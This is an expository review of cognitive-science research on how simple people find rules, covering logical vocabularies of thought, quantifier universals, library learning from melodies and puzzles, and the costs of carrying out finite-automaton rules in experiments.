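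With b set to 3, the model predicted error rates of 0, 17, 24, 24, 25 and 48 per cent for the six classic types, which matches the usual order of difficulty. With b set to 1, Type II becomes harder than Types III to V, as it is for people when the features are difficult to separate by eye. Goodman and colleagues leave open whether this match is a coincidence.

Rational Rules reached 98 per cent, but two older models did about as well on the same data. RULEX, which looks for a simple rule and then for exceptions to it, also reached 98 per cent, and the context model, which compares objects with stored examples, reached 96. Rational Rules has the advantage of only one adjustable number, while the others have at least four. The fit is weak evidence about vocabulary, because Goodman and colleagues assumed lists of alternatives and did not try other grammars.

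### Comparing vocabularies

Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman tried other grammars in *The Logical Primitives of Thought* (2016). They reasoned that different vocabularies make different rules short and so predict different mistakes on the way to the right answer. If people find "red or square" easier than the XOR rule, for example, that is evidence against a vocabulary in which the two are equally long.

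They recruited 1,596 people online to learn 108 concepts. Each person had to work out the meaning of "wudsy", a word in an alien language. The screen showed a set of one to five objects, which varied among three shapes, three colours and three sizes. People said which objects were wudsy and then saw the correct answers, which stayed on the screen during later sets. After a mistake, they had to wait five seconds. Each concept had two fixed sequences of 25 sets, or about 75 judgements, and about 20 people completed each sequence. People were right 78 per cent of the time, compared with the 56 per cent expected from guessing "wudsy" at random as often as it was the correct answer.

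The learning model resembles Rational Rules but gives older examples less weight. In the fitted versions, an example ten places back carried about a tenth of the weight of a recent one. Piantadosi and colleagues fitted each vocabulary's probabilities to people's answers on one sequence for each concept and tested them on the other. This makes it harder for a vocabulary to score best merely because it has more adjustable parameters.

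The table below shows the results for the purely Boolean concepts. The "gap" is the difference in log-likelihood from the best vocabulary, so a larger gap means the model assigned a lower probability to people's answers. The other columns give the share of variance explained, first in individual judgements and then in the average accuracy for each concept.

| Vocabulary | Gap | Judgements | Average accuracy |
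|---|---|---|---|
| and, or, not, if–then, if and only if | 0 | 88% | 60% |
| and, or, not, if and only if | 8 | 88% | 64% |
| "or" clauses joined by "and" | 36 | 89% | 69% |
| "and" clauses joined by "or" | 47 | 89% | 66% |
| and, or, not | 130 | 87% | 70% |
| and, or, not, if–then | 144 | 87% | 70% |
| Horn clauses ("if a and b and c, then d") | 185 | 87% | 65% |
| not-and (NAND) only | 519 | 84% | 61% |
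| not-or (NOR) only | 563 | 85% | 58% |
| the top vocabulary, with no preference for short rules | 2,825 | 77% | 6% |
| stored examples instead of rules | 7,338 | 55% | 15% |
| single features only | 15,374 | 54% | 14% |

The preference for short rules matters far more than the choice of connectives. Without that preference, even the best vocabulary explains almost none of the differences in difficulty between concepts. The data also count heavily against NAND and NOR as the vocabulary in which people's rules are short. Either one can express every Boolean concept by itself, so it would be the smallest possible set of primitives.

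The evidence for anything richer than "and", "or" and "not" is weaker. Piantadosi and colleagues found no significant difference between this plain vocabulary and the winner, although they note that their test was probably very conservative. When they repeated the whole analysis, the top four vocabularies changed order but stayed ahead of the rest. Two of those four have no extra connectives, only restrictions on how "and", "or" and "not" may combine. The plain vocabulary also predicts the average accuracy for each concept better than the winner does, explaining 70 per cent of the variance compared with 60. The extra connectives therefore don't seem to help with Feldman's question of which concepts are hard.

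"If and only if" is the opposite of XOR, so a vocabulary that contains it can write XOR in very few symbols. The vocabularies with and without it differed most on the XOR concepts, though only slightly. People found the XOR concepts the hardest of the purely Boolean ones, while "circle or blue" was among the easiest third of all 108. This is consistent with a vocabulary that writes XOR in few symbols, because the fitted grammar gives "if and only if" a low probability and therefore a long code. In the small grammar above, an XOR symbol with a probability of 1/100 would bring "red or square, but not both" to 10.6 bits, well below the 18.3 bits it takes to spell the rule out and well above the 6.6 bits for "red or square". Goodwin and Johnson-Laird's objection therefore applies to counts of symbols or feature mentions, but is much weaker when each symbol has its own length in bits.

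### "Some" and "every"

Most of the 108 concepts depend on the other objects in the set, as "the same shape as a blue object" does. No Boolean formula about a single object can express these, so Piantadosi and colleagues extended the best Boolean vocabulary with five optional families of primitives. First-order quantification covers statements about some or every object, such as "another object has the same shape". Second-order quantification covers statements about some or every property or group, such as "there is a property that all the large objects share". People's answers fitted vocabularies that included first-order quantification but left out second-order quantification.

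Some of the first-order concepts were easy, such as "one of the largest, and blue", which was in the easiest third along with "circle or blue". But a rule can be long even in a vocabulary that can express it. "Exactly one other object is the same colour" needs two quantifiers, one to state that such an object exists and another to rule out any more. Given the same examples as the participants, the model learned only "another object is the same colour". The "exactly one" concept was in the hardest third for people too.

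The same division exists for sequences. Over finite sequences, linear temporal logic (LTL) can express exactly the rules that first-order logic can, a result that goes back to Kamp (1968). Finite automata correspond to a restricted form of second-order logic, as Büchi showed in 1960, and can express parity rules, which no LTL formula can. If people's preference for first-order rules carries over from sets of shapes to sequences of events, they should find parity rules hard, and LTL formula length should be a better guide than state count to which rules they judge simple. The wudsy experiment cannot confirm this, since its objects had no order.

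### How much the choice of vocabulary matters

Piantadosi and colleagues compared a handful of hand-picked Boolean vocabularies. Carcassi and Szymanik (2022), in *Neural Networks Track the Logical Complexity of Boolean Concepts*, went through the full range systematically. They began with the 16 possible operators on one or two inputs and dropped those that never shorten a formula or that duplicate another, which left nine. These nine can be combined into 512 vocabularies, of which 468 can express every Boolean concept. Some of the 468 give every concept the same length as another vocabulary does, so only 358 are distinct.

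They list the shortest formulas for two features in three vocabularies. Counting operators and feature mentions together, the lengths for three familiar rules are:

| Rule | NAND only | and, or, not, NOR | or, not, XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| red and square | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| red or square | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| red or square, but not both | 11 | 7 | 3 |

"Red and square" is shorter than the XOR rule in two of the vocabularies and twice as long in the third. All three vocabularies can express the same concepts, so we can't choose between them by arguing about what people are able to think.

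Four yes-or-no features give 16 objects and 65,536 possible categories. *Cognitive Thermometers* (Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2026) reports that no category needs more than eight operator symbols when all nine operators are available. With NAND alone the maximum is 16, and with only "or" and "not" it is 35. The NAND figure is uncertain, because Carcassi and Szymanik put it at 26. Either NAND figure is at least twice the maximum with all nine operators.

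### Can experiments identify the vocabulary?

In *The Boolean Language of Thought is recoverable from learning data* (2023), Carcassi and Szymanik simulated learners with known vocabularies and tested whether the learners' answers alone were enough to identify which of the 358 vocabularies each one used. If this fails with simulated learners, who follow the model exactly, it is unlikely to work with people.

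The later summary of the results in *Cognitive Thermometers* is hard to reconcile with the earlier paper's title. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik write that the vocabulary can be recovered only with few operators, a strong preference for short rules and a favourable experimental design, and that recovery succeeded in "well under one percent" of the simulations. Szymanik co-wrote both works.

Szymanik's lecture slides, *Abstracting (in) the Language of Thought*, give details that resolve most of the conflict. In one kind of simulated experiment, learners saw between 1 and 15 members of a category and then judged the remaining objects. Carcassi and Szymanik ran this 25,776 times, once for every combination of vocabulary, number of examples, number of participants (from 1 to 250) and strength of the preference for short rules. The experimenter recovered the true vocabulary better with more participants,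 a stronger preference and fewer operators. In the other kind, learners judged all 16 objects one at a time and were told after each whether they were right. This was run 1,432 times, with up to 250 participants. When the preference for short rules was strong, the experimenter recovered most of the true vocabularies and seldom settled on a wrong one. Choosing each object to be as informative as possible did not help.

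The title is accurate for the most favourable conditions, and the summary in *Cognitive Thermometers* is right that those conditions are narrow. Its percentage is misleading without the breakdown, because the experiments with feedback make up only 5 per cent of all the runs, so even a high success rate in some of them would barely change the overall average. Szymanik concludes that the search for a language of thought may be productive, but will be much harder with real people.

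The wudsy data support this caution. To fit people's answers, Piantadosi and colleagues had to let their model treat about half of the labels as noise. Their winning vocabulary also has five connectives, and large vocabularies were the hardest to recover even from noiseless simulations of the model. It is therefore not surprising that they could not separate their top four vocabularies. Their rejection of NAND and NOR is safer, because the gaps exceed 500 points and each of these vocabularies has a single operator.

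So collecting more answers of the same kind may not be enough. Szymanik argues that the field needs better theory to narrow down the candidates. The vocabulary may vary between people and change with experience, in which case there is no single set of primitives to find.

### Evidence from the words languages have

The words that languages contain offer a different kind of evidence, because people presumably coin short words for meanings they find natural. Quantifiers such as "some", "every" and "most" are a good test case. Almost all of them share three properties, which linguists call semantic universals:

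- Monotonicity means that a true sentence stays true when its predicate becomes more general, or else when it becomes more specific. If most people in Seattle like hiking, then most of them like being outdoors. "At least six or at most two" is not monotone.
- Quantity means that only the numbers matter, and not which individuals are involved.
- Conservativity means that to check "most dogs bark", one need only look at the dogs.

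van de Pol, Lodder and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifiers satisfying semantic universals have shorter minimal description length*, generated a large collection of possible quantifiers from a grammar and asked whether those with the three properties were simpler. They measured simplicity in two ways. One was the length of the shortest expression in the grammar. The other was an approximation to Kolmogorov complexity, the Lempel–Ziv measure, which writes out the quantifier's truth value in every possible situation as a string of 0s and 1s and measures how many repeated patterns the string contains.

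The two measures agree only in part. Quantifiers with any of the three properties had shorter expressions in the grammar. Van de Pol and colleagues found that monotone quantifiers were also simpler on the Lempel–Ziv measure, but they found no robust pattern for quantity or conservativity.

The Lempel–Ziv measure does not need a list of primitives, but it replaces the arbitrary choice of operators with an arbitrary choice of how to write quantifiers as strings. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik point out that different encodings can put quantifiers in a different order of complexity. Grammar-based length has the better record for quantifiers, although the researchers also chose the grammar. Quantifiers may also owe their shared properties to something other than simplicity, such as usefulness in conversation.

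Learning experiments avoid that last problem because the experimenter can make up the words. Ramotowska, van Maanen and Szymanik (2026) taught adults a new quantifier in an artificial language. According to Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, how well people learned it depended on the same universals, including monotonicity. But the participants already spoke a language whose quantifiers have these properties, so such meanings may have been easier to learn because they were familiar.

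## Does experience change which rules are short for a person?

Experience changes which rules people find simple, sometimes within ten minutes. In one pair of experiments, 38 per cent of people worked out a rule from six examples shown in one order, but only 6 per cent did when the same examples were shown in another order. The rule's length under a fixed grammar is the same in both cases. The leading explanation is library learning, in which a learner stores a useful pattern under a name and later uses it as if it were a primitive.

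### What a stored pattern saves

The coffee errand takes five symbols to write in LTL. If the agent must also never break a decoration, the formula grows to nine symbols: "eventually (coffee and eventually office) and always not decoration". A learner who has already stored the errand under the name D can write "D and always not decoration", which has only five.

The definition of D takes up five symbols, and each use saves four, so storing the errand shortens the total description once D is used at least twice. The smallest automaton for the new task has four states regardless of what the learner has stored.

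### Melodies as short programs

Zhou, Nagy and colleagues (2026), in *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning*, modelled this process and tested it on melodies. Their model describes a melody as a chain of small programs, such as "go up from D for three notes" or "play B four times". It looks for programs that minimise

loss = number of wrong notes + β × description length

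where β sets how much saving memory matters compared with accuracy.

Suppose a learner has to remember the notes D, E, F, B, B, B, B, with β set to 2 and length counted in symbols instead of bits for simplicity. The exact description, "up D 3, repeat B 4", has six symbols and a loss of 12. "Repeat B 7" has three symbols and gets three notes wrong, for a loss of 9, so the learner does better to remember the notes inaccurately. Once the learner has stored "up D 3" under a name, the exact description has only four symbols and its loss falls to 8, which is lower than the loss for "repeat B 7".

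The model has two libraries. The local library holds patterns from the current melody and starts empty with each new one, while the global library keeps patterns across melodies. In simplified form, the probability that the model uses a pattern next is proportional to

n_local + α_local · n_global + α_local · α_global · H

Here n_local and n_global count past uses in each library, and H is the pattern's probability under a fixed grammar. The two α values control how likely the model is to move from the local library to the global one, and from the global library to generating a new pattern. Suppose both α values are 1 and two patterns each have an H of 1/1000. If the learner has used one pattern three times in this melody and twice before, and has never used the other, the familiar pattern is about 5,000 times as probable, so its description is 12.3 bits shorter.

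At each step, the model considers only a few candidate programs, and when new notes arrive, it can revise only its last few choices. Both limits vary at random around averages that Zhou and colleagues fit to each person.

The study had 100 participants, recruited online, and the analysis covers 96 of them because the data for four did not save properly. Each person worked through five real melodies, simplified to six different notes and cut into segments of about 15 notes. People played a segment by following cues on the screen and then tried to reproduce it from memory. After five segments, they improvised a sixth that they had never seen.

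In recall, people got 46 per cent of the notes wrong, compared with 83 per cent expected from random guessing and 64 per cent from predicting each note from the one before it. The most common errors were simplifications, in which the notes a person played had a more compact program than the correct ones. Simplifications had a frequency of 0.29, compared with 0.06 for copying earlier notes, 0.05 for playing the right notes at the wrong time and 0.01 for shifting a passage up or down. The comparison favours simplifications a little, because a shift must match the original exactly, while any stretch that compresses better than the original can count as a simplification.

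Reaction times also suggest that people grouped the notes. Unusually long pauses divided their playing into runs of about 4.8 notes, and people slowed down where the two-library model started a new program. That model predicted the slowing more strongly than any of its rivals. However, a model with one library and a model with a fixed grammar put many of their boundaries in similar places, so the pauses are better evidence for programs than for two libraries.

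Zhou and colleagues then fitted five models to each person's recall, note by note.

| Model | What it can store | People it fitted best |
|---|---|---|
| Two libraries | Programs, within and across melodies | 53 |
| One library | Programs, across melodies | 21 |
| Fixed grammar | Nothing | 17 |
| Repetition | Runs of a single note | 3 |
| Chunking | Exact strings of notes | 2 |

Some form of library therefore gave the best fit for 79 of the 96 people. The two-library model also predicted the improvised segments best.

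It is harder to show that people's libraries grew during the experiment. Practice alone, measured by how many segments and melodies a person had completed, explained less than 15 per cent of the variance in performance. Adding the models' description lengths improved the prediction of recall errors, but the lengths from the fixed grammar, which do not change with experience, helped too. Zhou and colleagues did not systematically vary the order of the melodies, and they leave that test to future work. The "path-dependent" in their title describes how the model works, and the experiment does not establish that people learn in the same way.

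### A short rule can be hard to find

Zhao, Lucas and Bramley (2023), in *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition*, did vary the order. In their task, a "magic egg" with stripes and spots touches a stick and changes its number of segments. The rule was

new segments = stripes × segments − spots

which has five symbols on the right-hand side. Their model's vocabulary has seven values (stripes, spots, segments and the numbers 0 to 3) and three operations (plus, minus and times). These make 147 expressions with three symbols and 6,174 with five, though many are equivalent. If the learner has already stored "stripes × segments", that pattern becomes an eighth value. The rule then has three symbols, and there are only 192 expressions of that length to search.

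A rule is short if it takes few symbols to write in the learner's current vocabulary, and findable if the learner's limited search is likely to reach it. Storing a pattern helps make rules both shorter and easier to find, but a person can still miss a short rule by never considering it.

Across four experiments, 570 people tried to work out what the eggs did. In the first two experiments, one group saw three examples in which only stripes mattered, then three with both stripes and spots. Another group saw the two batches in the opposite order. All six examples stayed on the screen, so both groups ended with the same evidence.

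| | Stripes first | Stripes and spots first |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions for new cases that matched the rule | 44.7% | 22.6% |
| People who stated the rule | 37.8% | 6% |

Among people who saw the harder examples first, 89 per cent began with a complicated guess, such as a separate rule for each example. Half of these people kept their guess or made it more elaborate after seeing the easy examples.

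Zhao and colleagues compared a library model with a version of Rational Rules, which uses a fixed grammar. With 100,000 candidate rules, the fixed grammar tended to find the true rule in either order, which people did not. The library model fitted best with very little search. It ran just two rounds and was about 400 times as likely to try one step of composition as two. Since the rule's length in the original vocabulary was the same for everyone, this is good evidence that the second group's problem was finding the rule.

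In other conditions, the examples fitted two rules of equal length, and the stored pattern should have broken the tie:

| Rule | Nothing stored | "Stripes × segments" stored | "Segments − spots" stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| (stripes × segments) − spots | 5 symbols | 3 | 5 |
| stripes × (segments − spots) | 5 symbols | 5 | 3 |

When people learned about stripes first, about a quarter stated the first rule and almost nobody stated the second, as the table predicts. When they learned about spots first, more people should have stated the second rule than the first, but only five of 126 (about 4 per cent) stated the second, while 8.7 per cent stated the first. People apparently prefer to combine parts by adding or subtracting, and ten minutes of experience did not overcome that preference.

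### A cheaper kind of simplicity

If people cannot search for the shortest description, they may rely on something easier to compute. Rubino, Dayan and Wu tested this in *Simplicity guides the discovery and use of compositionality* (2026), using mazes with hidden paths. At each step, people chose left, right or up and immediately learned whether they were correct. In the first two experiments, with 66 and 59 people, each path combined two four-step patterns, A and B, in an order such as ABABABAB.

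Rubino and colleagues scored each path by counting the repetitions and mirror images among its fragments, without looking for one description of the whole path. This count predicted people's accuracy better than either the length of the shortest expression in a language of thought or a standard compression algorithm. Time pressure made people less accurate but did not weaken their preference for simple arrangements of A and B.

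Experience shifted this preference only slightly. In the second experiment, people who happened to encounter simpler arrangements in the first half showed a stronger preference for them in the second. The reported effect was 1.24, apparently a ratio where 1 means no change. The corresponding figure was 1.14 in the third experiment, in which 60 people followed paths with no built-in patterns. Favouring simple sequences did not make people more accurate on these paths, yet the preference did not fade over 20 mazes. The title of an earlier paper by the same researchers, *Biases towards compositionally simpler hypotheses are robust and unaffected by learning* (2023), therefore looks slightly too strong.

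### When earlier rules get in the way

A simple rule learned early can also keep people from finding a better one. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 207 people to sort cartoon bugs into good and bad. The category was Type V of the six classic types, in which one feature sorts six of the eight objects correctly and the other two are exceptions. Three groups saw the same total number of exceptions, but one group saw more of them as training went on, another saw fewer, and the third saw the same mixture throughout.

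In the final test, 65 per cent of the first group followed the full rule with its exceptions, compared with 19 per cent of the second and 44 per cent of the third. The second group's result may exaggerate the effect of order, because its last block of training contained no exceptions and people may have forgotten them. To check this, Rubruck and colleagues added a balanced block to the end of training in simulated learners. Seeing exceptions early was then no longer a disadvantage, but seeing them late still helped.

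In a second experiment, 1,027 people first learned a different set of bugs, either by a one-feature rule or by an XOR rule on two features. They then learned the task with exceptions. The table shows how many followed the full rule by the last block of training.

| Earlier task | Exceptions mixed in throughout | Exceptions introduced gradually |
|---|---|---|
| One-feature rule | 41.7% | 78.8% |
| XOR rule | 51.4% | 73.4% |

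People who had first done the one-feature task were less likely to learn the full rule when exceptions were mixed in from the start. They also benefited more when the exceptions were introduced gradually.

The simulated learners in this study, small neural networks with no grammar or library of named patterns, showed similar order effects. Early training on one feature left them barely responding to the others, and gradually introducing exceptions helped to reverse this. An order effect alone therefore does not show that people store sub-rules. The egg experiments provide more specific evidence, because 79 per cent of the people who first concluded that one feature multiplies went on to state the full rule, which contains that idea.

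The choice of examples matters as well as their order. In *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, 295 learners identified reusable patterns better when their teachers produced simpler sequences. They learned better from human teachers than from any other source, including examples from a model of good teaching.

### How far does the measure move?

These studies report shifts in people's behaviour, which can be roughly converted to bits. In the Bayesian models of concept learning, each extra bit of length halves a rule's prior odds. Showing the same examples in a different order does not change how well any rule fits them. So if people arrive at rules in proportion to their probability, a doubling of the odds that they arrive at a rule corresponds to that rule becoming one bit shorter relative to its rivals.

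| Change in experience | People who reached the rule | Equivalent shift |
|---|---|---|
| Eggs: easy examples first instead of last | 6% → 37.8% | 3.3 bits |
| Bugs: exceptions introduced gradually instead of mixed in | 44.4% → 65.3% | 1.2 bits |
| Bugs: earlier XOR task instead of one-feature task, exceptions mixed in | 41.7% → 51.4% | 0.6 bits |

Shifts of this size could reorder rules of similar length, but they would not close the 9.3-bit gap between the coffee errand and the parity rule in the simple code for automata, although bits in different codes are only loosely comparable. The figures probably overstate the change in length, since some of the effect comes from whether people find the rule at all. But these sessions lasted ten to forty minutes, while people have had decades to store patterns like "fetch something, then deliver it".

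A fixed code can therefore match human judgements of simplicity only for people with a particular history at a particular time. Endress (2022) argues in *In defense of epicycles* that measures of complexity should build on the primitives of actual learners, even if this makes the explanations more complicated. An automaton learner would then need a code that changes as the learner stores new patterns. Even with such a code, a program that always finds the shortest rule would differ from people, who often settle for a longer rule because they never find the shorter one.

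## What makes an automaton hard for a person to carry out?

Once a person knows a rule, following it gets harder as the number of states grows. This is the best support so far for state count as a measure of human simplicity. But difficulty depends on the number of states in the rule as the person pictures it, which can be more or fewer than in the smallest automaton for that rule. In the experiments below, people received the rule at the start and only had to apply it.

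### Fourteen rules and their prices

Oprea recruited 275 people, mostly undergraduates at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Each carried out 14 rules in random order, typing one of two letters before each of twenty random events. If the computer later drew a rule for payment, the participant earned $4 for a perfect run on it and nothing otherwise.

After people named their lowest price for repeating each rule, the computer drew a payment between $2 and $6. If the payment was at least the person's price, they could get the rule for that payment. If not, they could get the single-letter task for $2. A person's answer affected which task they got but not how much that task paid, so they had no reason to exaggerate.

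In the table, x and y are the letters people typed, and a and b are the events. Each rule starts again after its last step unless it ends in "for ever". "Extra arrows" is the number of transitions minus the number of states. The cost is the average amount above $2 that people asked for.

| Rule | States | Extra arrows | Cost | Seconds | Runs with a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x until a, then y for ever | 2 | 1 | $0.69 | 15 | 1% |
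| x until a, x once more, then y for ever | 3 | 1 | $0.78 | 20 | 1% |
| x until a, y once, x once, then y for ever | 4 | 1 | $0.89 | 31 | 4% |
| x until b, y until a | 2 | 2 | $1.00 | 57 | 8% |
| x until a, y until a | 2 | 2 | $1.00 | 60 | 17% |
| x until the third b, y until a | 4 | 4 | $1.23 | 49 | 7% |
| x until a, x once more, y until a | 3 | 2 | $1.29 | 67 | 15% |
| x until a and later b, y until a | 3 | 3 | $1.33 | 63 | 24% |
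| x until a, y until b, x until b, then y for ever | 4 | 3 | $1.38 | 35 | 4% |
| x until a, y once, x once, y until a | 4 | 2 | $1.47 | 74 | 21% |
| x until a, y until b, x once, y until a | 4 | 3 | $1.59 | 76 | 19% |
| x until a, later b and later another b, y until a | 4 | 4 | $1.60 | 69 | 29% |
| x until a, y until b, x until b, y until a | 4 | 4 | $1.73 | 74 | 16% |
| x until b, y until a, x until b, y until a | 4 | 4 | $1.79 | 73 | 9% |

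These figures come from Oprea's manuscript. The journal printed a one-page erratum in February 2021.

Most people could follow the rules, and the median person made a mistake on only one of the 14. But people still disliked the rules, and more than 90 per cent would give up something to avoid them. Fear of losing money through mistakes explains little of this dislike. In the *Online Appendix for "What Makes a Rule Complex?"*, Oprea repeats the analysis for people who made at most one mistake, and the same features of the rules still raise the amount people would give up to avoid them, though by somewhat less.

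"X until a, y until a" is a parity rule, because x is the right letter whenever the number of a's so far is even. The hardest of the six classic concepts to learn was also a parity rule, yet people would pay no more to avoid "x until a, y until a" than to avoid "x until b, y until a", the other two-state rule that never finishes. They made mistakes at a higher rate on the parity rule because a person who loses track would have to count all the a's again. With "x until b, y until a", the right letter depends only on the latest event, so they can recover by looking at the screen.

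### States, transitions and absorbing states

Oprea used a regression to separate the effects of states and transitions. For rules without an absorbing state, apart from three special cases discussed below, its estimates amount to

cost = $0.90 + $0.24 × (states − 2) + $0.12 × (extra arrows − 1)

An added state therefore costs 24 cents, about a fifth of the average cost of a rule. It also adds about nine seconds and raises the chance of a mistake by nearly three percentage points. An added transition costs half as much as a state and has no clear effect on time or mistakes. This may be because each state is another set of instructions to keep separate, while an extra transition only adds a response to one of those sets, for an event the person could otherwise ignore.

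People differed widely, which the averages don't show. About 17 per cent named the same price for every rule, most of them because they never moved the slider from its starting position. Of the rest, nearly 90 per cent named higher prices for rules with more states, but only about two thirds did so for rules with more transitions.

For rules with an absorbing state, the estimates become

cost = $0.70 + $0.10 × (states − 2) + $0.25 × (extra arrows − 1)

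The starting cost is 20 cents lower, nearly the cost of a state, and each added state costs less than half as much as before. The higher cost of a transition is less certain, because it depends on the only absorbing rule with more than one extra transition.

An absorbing state has an even larger effect on time, saving about 44 seconds. This is partly because each event was equally likely to be a or b, so someone following "x until a, then y for ever" would see an a after two events on average, and then only had to press y for the rest of the run. The saving would presumably be smaller if people usually reached the absorbing state near the end of the run.

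Following a rule mentally is harder than typing each letter. Oprea showed 54 participants all twenty events at once and asked only for the last letter. They wanted about 30 cents more per rule, a larger increase than for an added state. Another group of 111 typed as usual but could see only the latest event and their latest letter. This did not significantly change the payment they wanted, the time they took or the number of mistakes they made.

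### Redundant states and counting

The last rule in the table, "x until b, y until a, x until b, y until a", is "x until b, y until a" written out twice. The two always require the same letters, so an automaton learner would return the same two-state machine for both. After carrying out both versions, people still asked $1.79 for the long one and $1.00 for the short one. They asked slightly more for the long version than for a rule that does need four states.

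Long instructions may be unpleasant in themselves. When Oprea added word count to the regression, its effect was not statistically significant, but the estimated cost of a state fell from 24 cents to 17. Rules with more states usually have longer descriptions, and 14 rules are too few to separate the two effects cleanly.

Across the 14 rules, average cost has a correlation of about 0.68 with the number of states in the rule as written, but only about 0.39 with the number in the smallest equivalent automaton, which is the number learners minimise. Only the redundant rule has a different count in the two calculations, so the second figure could be very different in another set of rules. Even so, people writing instructions can't assume that a rule is easy to follow because a program could reduce it to fewer states.

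Counting, by contrast, makes a rule easier to carry out. "X until the third b, y until a" needs four states, three of which only record how many b's have occurred. People wanted $1.23 to carry it out, compared with $1.73 for the four-state rule that has the same number of transitions but can't be carried out by counting. They also carried it out faster and made less than half as many mistakes.

Oprea explains this with a pushdown automaton, which is a finite automaton with a stack. A stack is a list of symbols that can be changed only at the top. Here it starts with two b's. While the person types x, each b they see removes a b from the stack. If they see a b when the stack is empty, they switch to y, and the next a refills the stack and sends them back to x. This takes two states and four extra arrows, and the first formula above then gives $1.26, very close to the observed price.

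The same idea explains the result for the rule "x until a, later b and later another b, y until a". Its stack has to hold different letters in order, so removing two states adds three transitions. At Oprea's prices, the change should save about 13 cents, and the estimated saving was 12 cents.

Pushdown automata also describe the whole set of rules slightly better than finite automata, explaining 25.4 per cent of the variation in cost, compared with 24 per cent, once differences between people are removed. The advantage comes from the two stack rules. Finite automata do slightly better when the analysis leaves out those two and the redundant rule. People may keep a count where it helps and track states otherwise.

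The comparison between counting and redundant states has a weakness. Oprea's instructions told people to wait until they had seen b three times, which already suggests counting, whereas people given the redundant rule had to discover the shortcut. The results show that people find a count easier than a chain of states, but not that they would turn such a chain into a count by themselves.

### Practice

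Practice makes a rule easier to carry out, but much of the benefit is specific to the letters used. Oprea assigned each of 84 people one of the two most expensive rules and had them carry it out ten times. Their average time fell by about a third. Among the 42 who had made almost no mistakes earlier, the price of the rule fell by 48 cents, as much as it would fall if the rule had two fewer states.

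Oprea then replaced all the letters but left the automaton unchanged. The price was only 25 cents below its original level, and nearly all of the gain in speed disappeared. People who had stored the rule as an abstract pattern could have substituted the new letters and carried on. Forming the stored patterns described in the studies of melodies and magic eggs may therefore take more varied practice than ten repetitions of one rule.

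### Which procedures people choose for themselves

People who dislike tracking states are likely to choose procedures with fewer states when they can. Experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly decide whether to cooperate, provide tentative evidence of this. Oprea used the results above to estimate how burdensome common strategies are to carry out. In most of the studies that Dal Bó and Fréchette reviewed, the five least burdensome accounted for more than three quarters of the strategies people used. But simple strategies may be popular for other reasons, including what the opponent is likely to do.

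Banovetz and Oprea (2023), in *Complexity and Procedural Choice*, tested the idea more directly by changing the effort of tracking states while keeping the payoffs the same. People played 20 games with two buttons. The button they pressed first paid 65 points every time throughout the game. The other paid a fixed amount that was equally likely to be 0, 65 or 100 points, and they had to press it to find out which. The game had a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round.

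The best plan is to try the other button straight away and go back only if it gives 0. This takes three states (on the first button, on the other button, and back on the first for good) if the person starts every game with the same button. If the starting button varies, the plan takes four states because the person also has to remember which button they started with. Always pressing the same button takes only one state, and so does pressing at random.

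One group of 60 people had to remember which buttons they had pressed and the payoff from each. The buttons changed letters and moved around the screen, so people could not keep a finger on the right key. For another group of 60, the computer displayed each button's payoff once the person had tried it. The table shows how people played in the last ten games. The remaining people fitted none of the three descriptions.

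| Procedure | States | Person keeps track | Computer keeps track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan | 3 or 4 | 35% | 72% |
| Seldom or never tries the other button | 1 or 2 | 18% | 12% |
| Ignores earlier results | 1 | 42% | 3% |

Some people in the first group may have misunderstood the game, but that can't be the whole explanation. Among people who made at most one mistake in a quiz on the instructions, half followed the best plan without the display and 85 per cent did with it. Of those who followed the best plan, 75 per cent without the display used the three-state version, always starting with the same button, while 79 per cent with the display used the four-state version. Always starting with the same button earns nothing extra, so it is hard to explain except as a way to have less to remember.

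The display could also have helped by drawing attention to the untried button, which it marked with a question mark. To check this, Banovetz and Oprea gave 61 more people the display for ten games and then took it away. In the second half, 38 per cent of them moved to a procedure with fewer states, compared with 7 per cent of those who kept the display. A separate memory task, which made the game harder without changing how people tracked states, left the mix of procedures almost unchanged.

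The button display helped a lot, whereas seeing past events made no difference in Oprea's experiment. The display gave people something close to the current state, while a list of past events still has to be interpreted. This suggests that people put much of their effort into working out what the past means for the next move, and less into remembering the events.

### "All", "even", "at least five" and "most"

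People also carry out something like an automaton when they check whether a sentence such as "an even number of the cars are blue" is true of a picture. They can look at the cars one at a time and update a state after each. In *Comprehension of Simple Quantifiers*, Szymanik and Zajenkowski (2008) tested whether the automaton for a quantifier predicts how long the check takes.

"All the cars are blue" needs two states, one for "no exception so far" and an absorbing state for "found an exception". "An even number" also needs two, but the automaton switches between them at every blue car. "At least five" needs six, for counts from zero to five. No finite automaton can check "more than half" for every possible number of cars, because the lead of one colour over the other can grow without limit. A pushdown automaton can check it by storing the lead on its stack.

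Forty Polish-speaking adults each judged 80 sentences about pictures of 15 cars. In a second experiment, reported in *Quantifiers and Working Memory* (2009), Szymanik and Zajenkowski had 60 people do a similar task while remembering four or six digits. For that experiment, the table shows times for four digits and accuracy averaged over both loads.

| Quantifier | States | Seconds | Correct | Seconds, with digits | Correct, with digits |
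|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all, some | 2 | 2.3 | 99% | not tested | not tested |
| even, odd | 2 | 5.8 | 91% | 6.6 | 80% |
| more than 4, less than 5 | 6 | not tested | not tested | 5.1 | 87% |
| more than 7, less than 8 | 9 | 6.0 | 92% | 6.8 | 81% |
| more than half, less than half | no finite number | 7.3 | 85% | 7.6 | 70% |

State count predicts response time well for the two pairs of number quantifiers, where going from six states to nine added about 1.6 seconds, or roughly half a second per state. It is a poor predictor for parity, since "even" and "odd" took more than twice as long as "all" and "some", which have the same number of states, and longer than "more than 4", which has three times as many. Szymanik and Zajenkowski describe the relation between parity and the larger numbers as unclear, because both took about equally long when people also had to remember digits.

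They suggest that loops may make parity harder, because its automaton returns to earlier states, while the automata for "all" and "at least five" never do. They also raise a simpler possibility, that people count the blue cars and then divide by two. Checking "even" would then take about as long as counting a similar number of cars. Counting would also explain why people did not find Oprea's parity rule especially costly. That rule told them when to switch letters, so it gave them the two-state automaton directly and they did not need to count. The short times for "all" and "some" may have little to do with automata, since one red car among blue ones is easy to spot.

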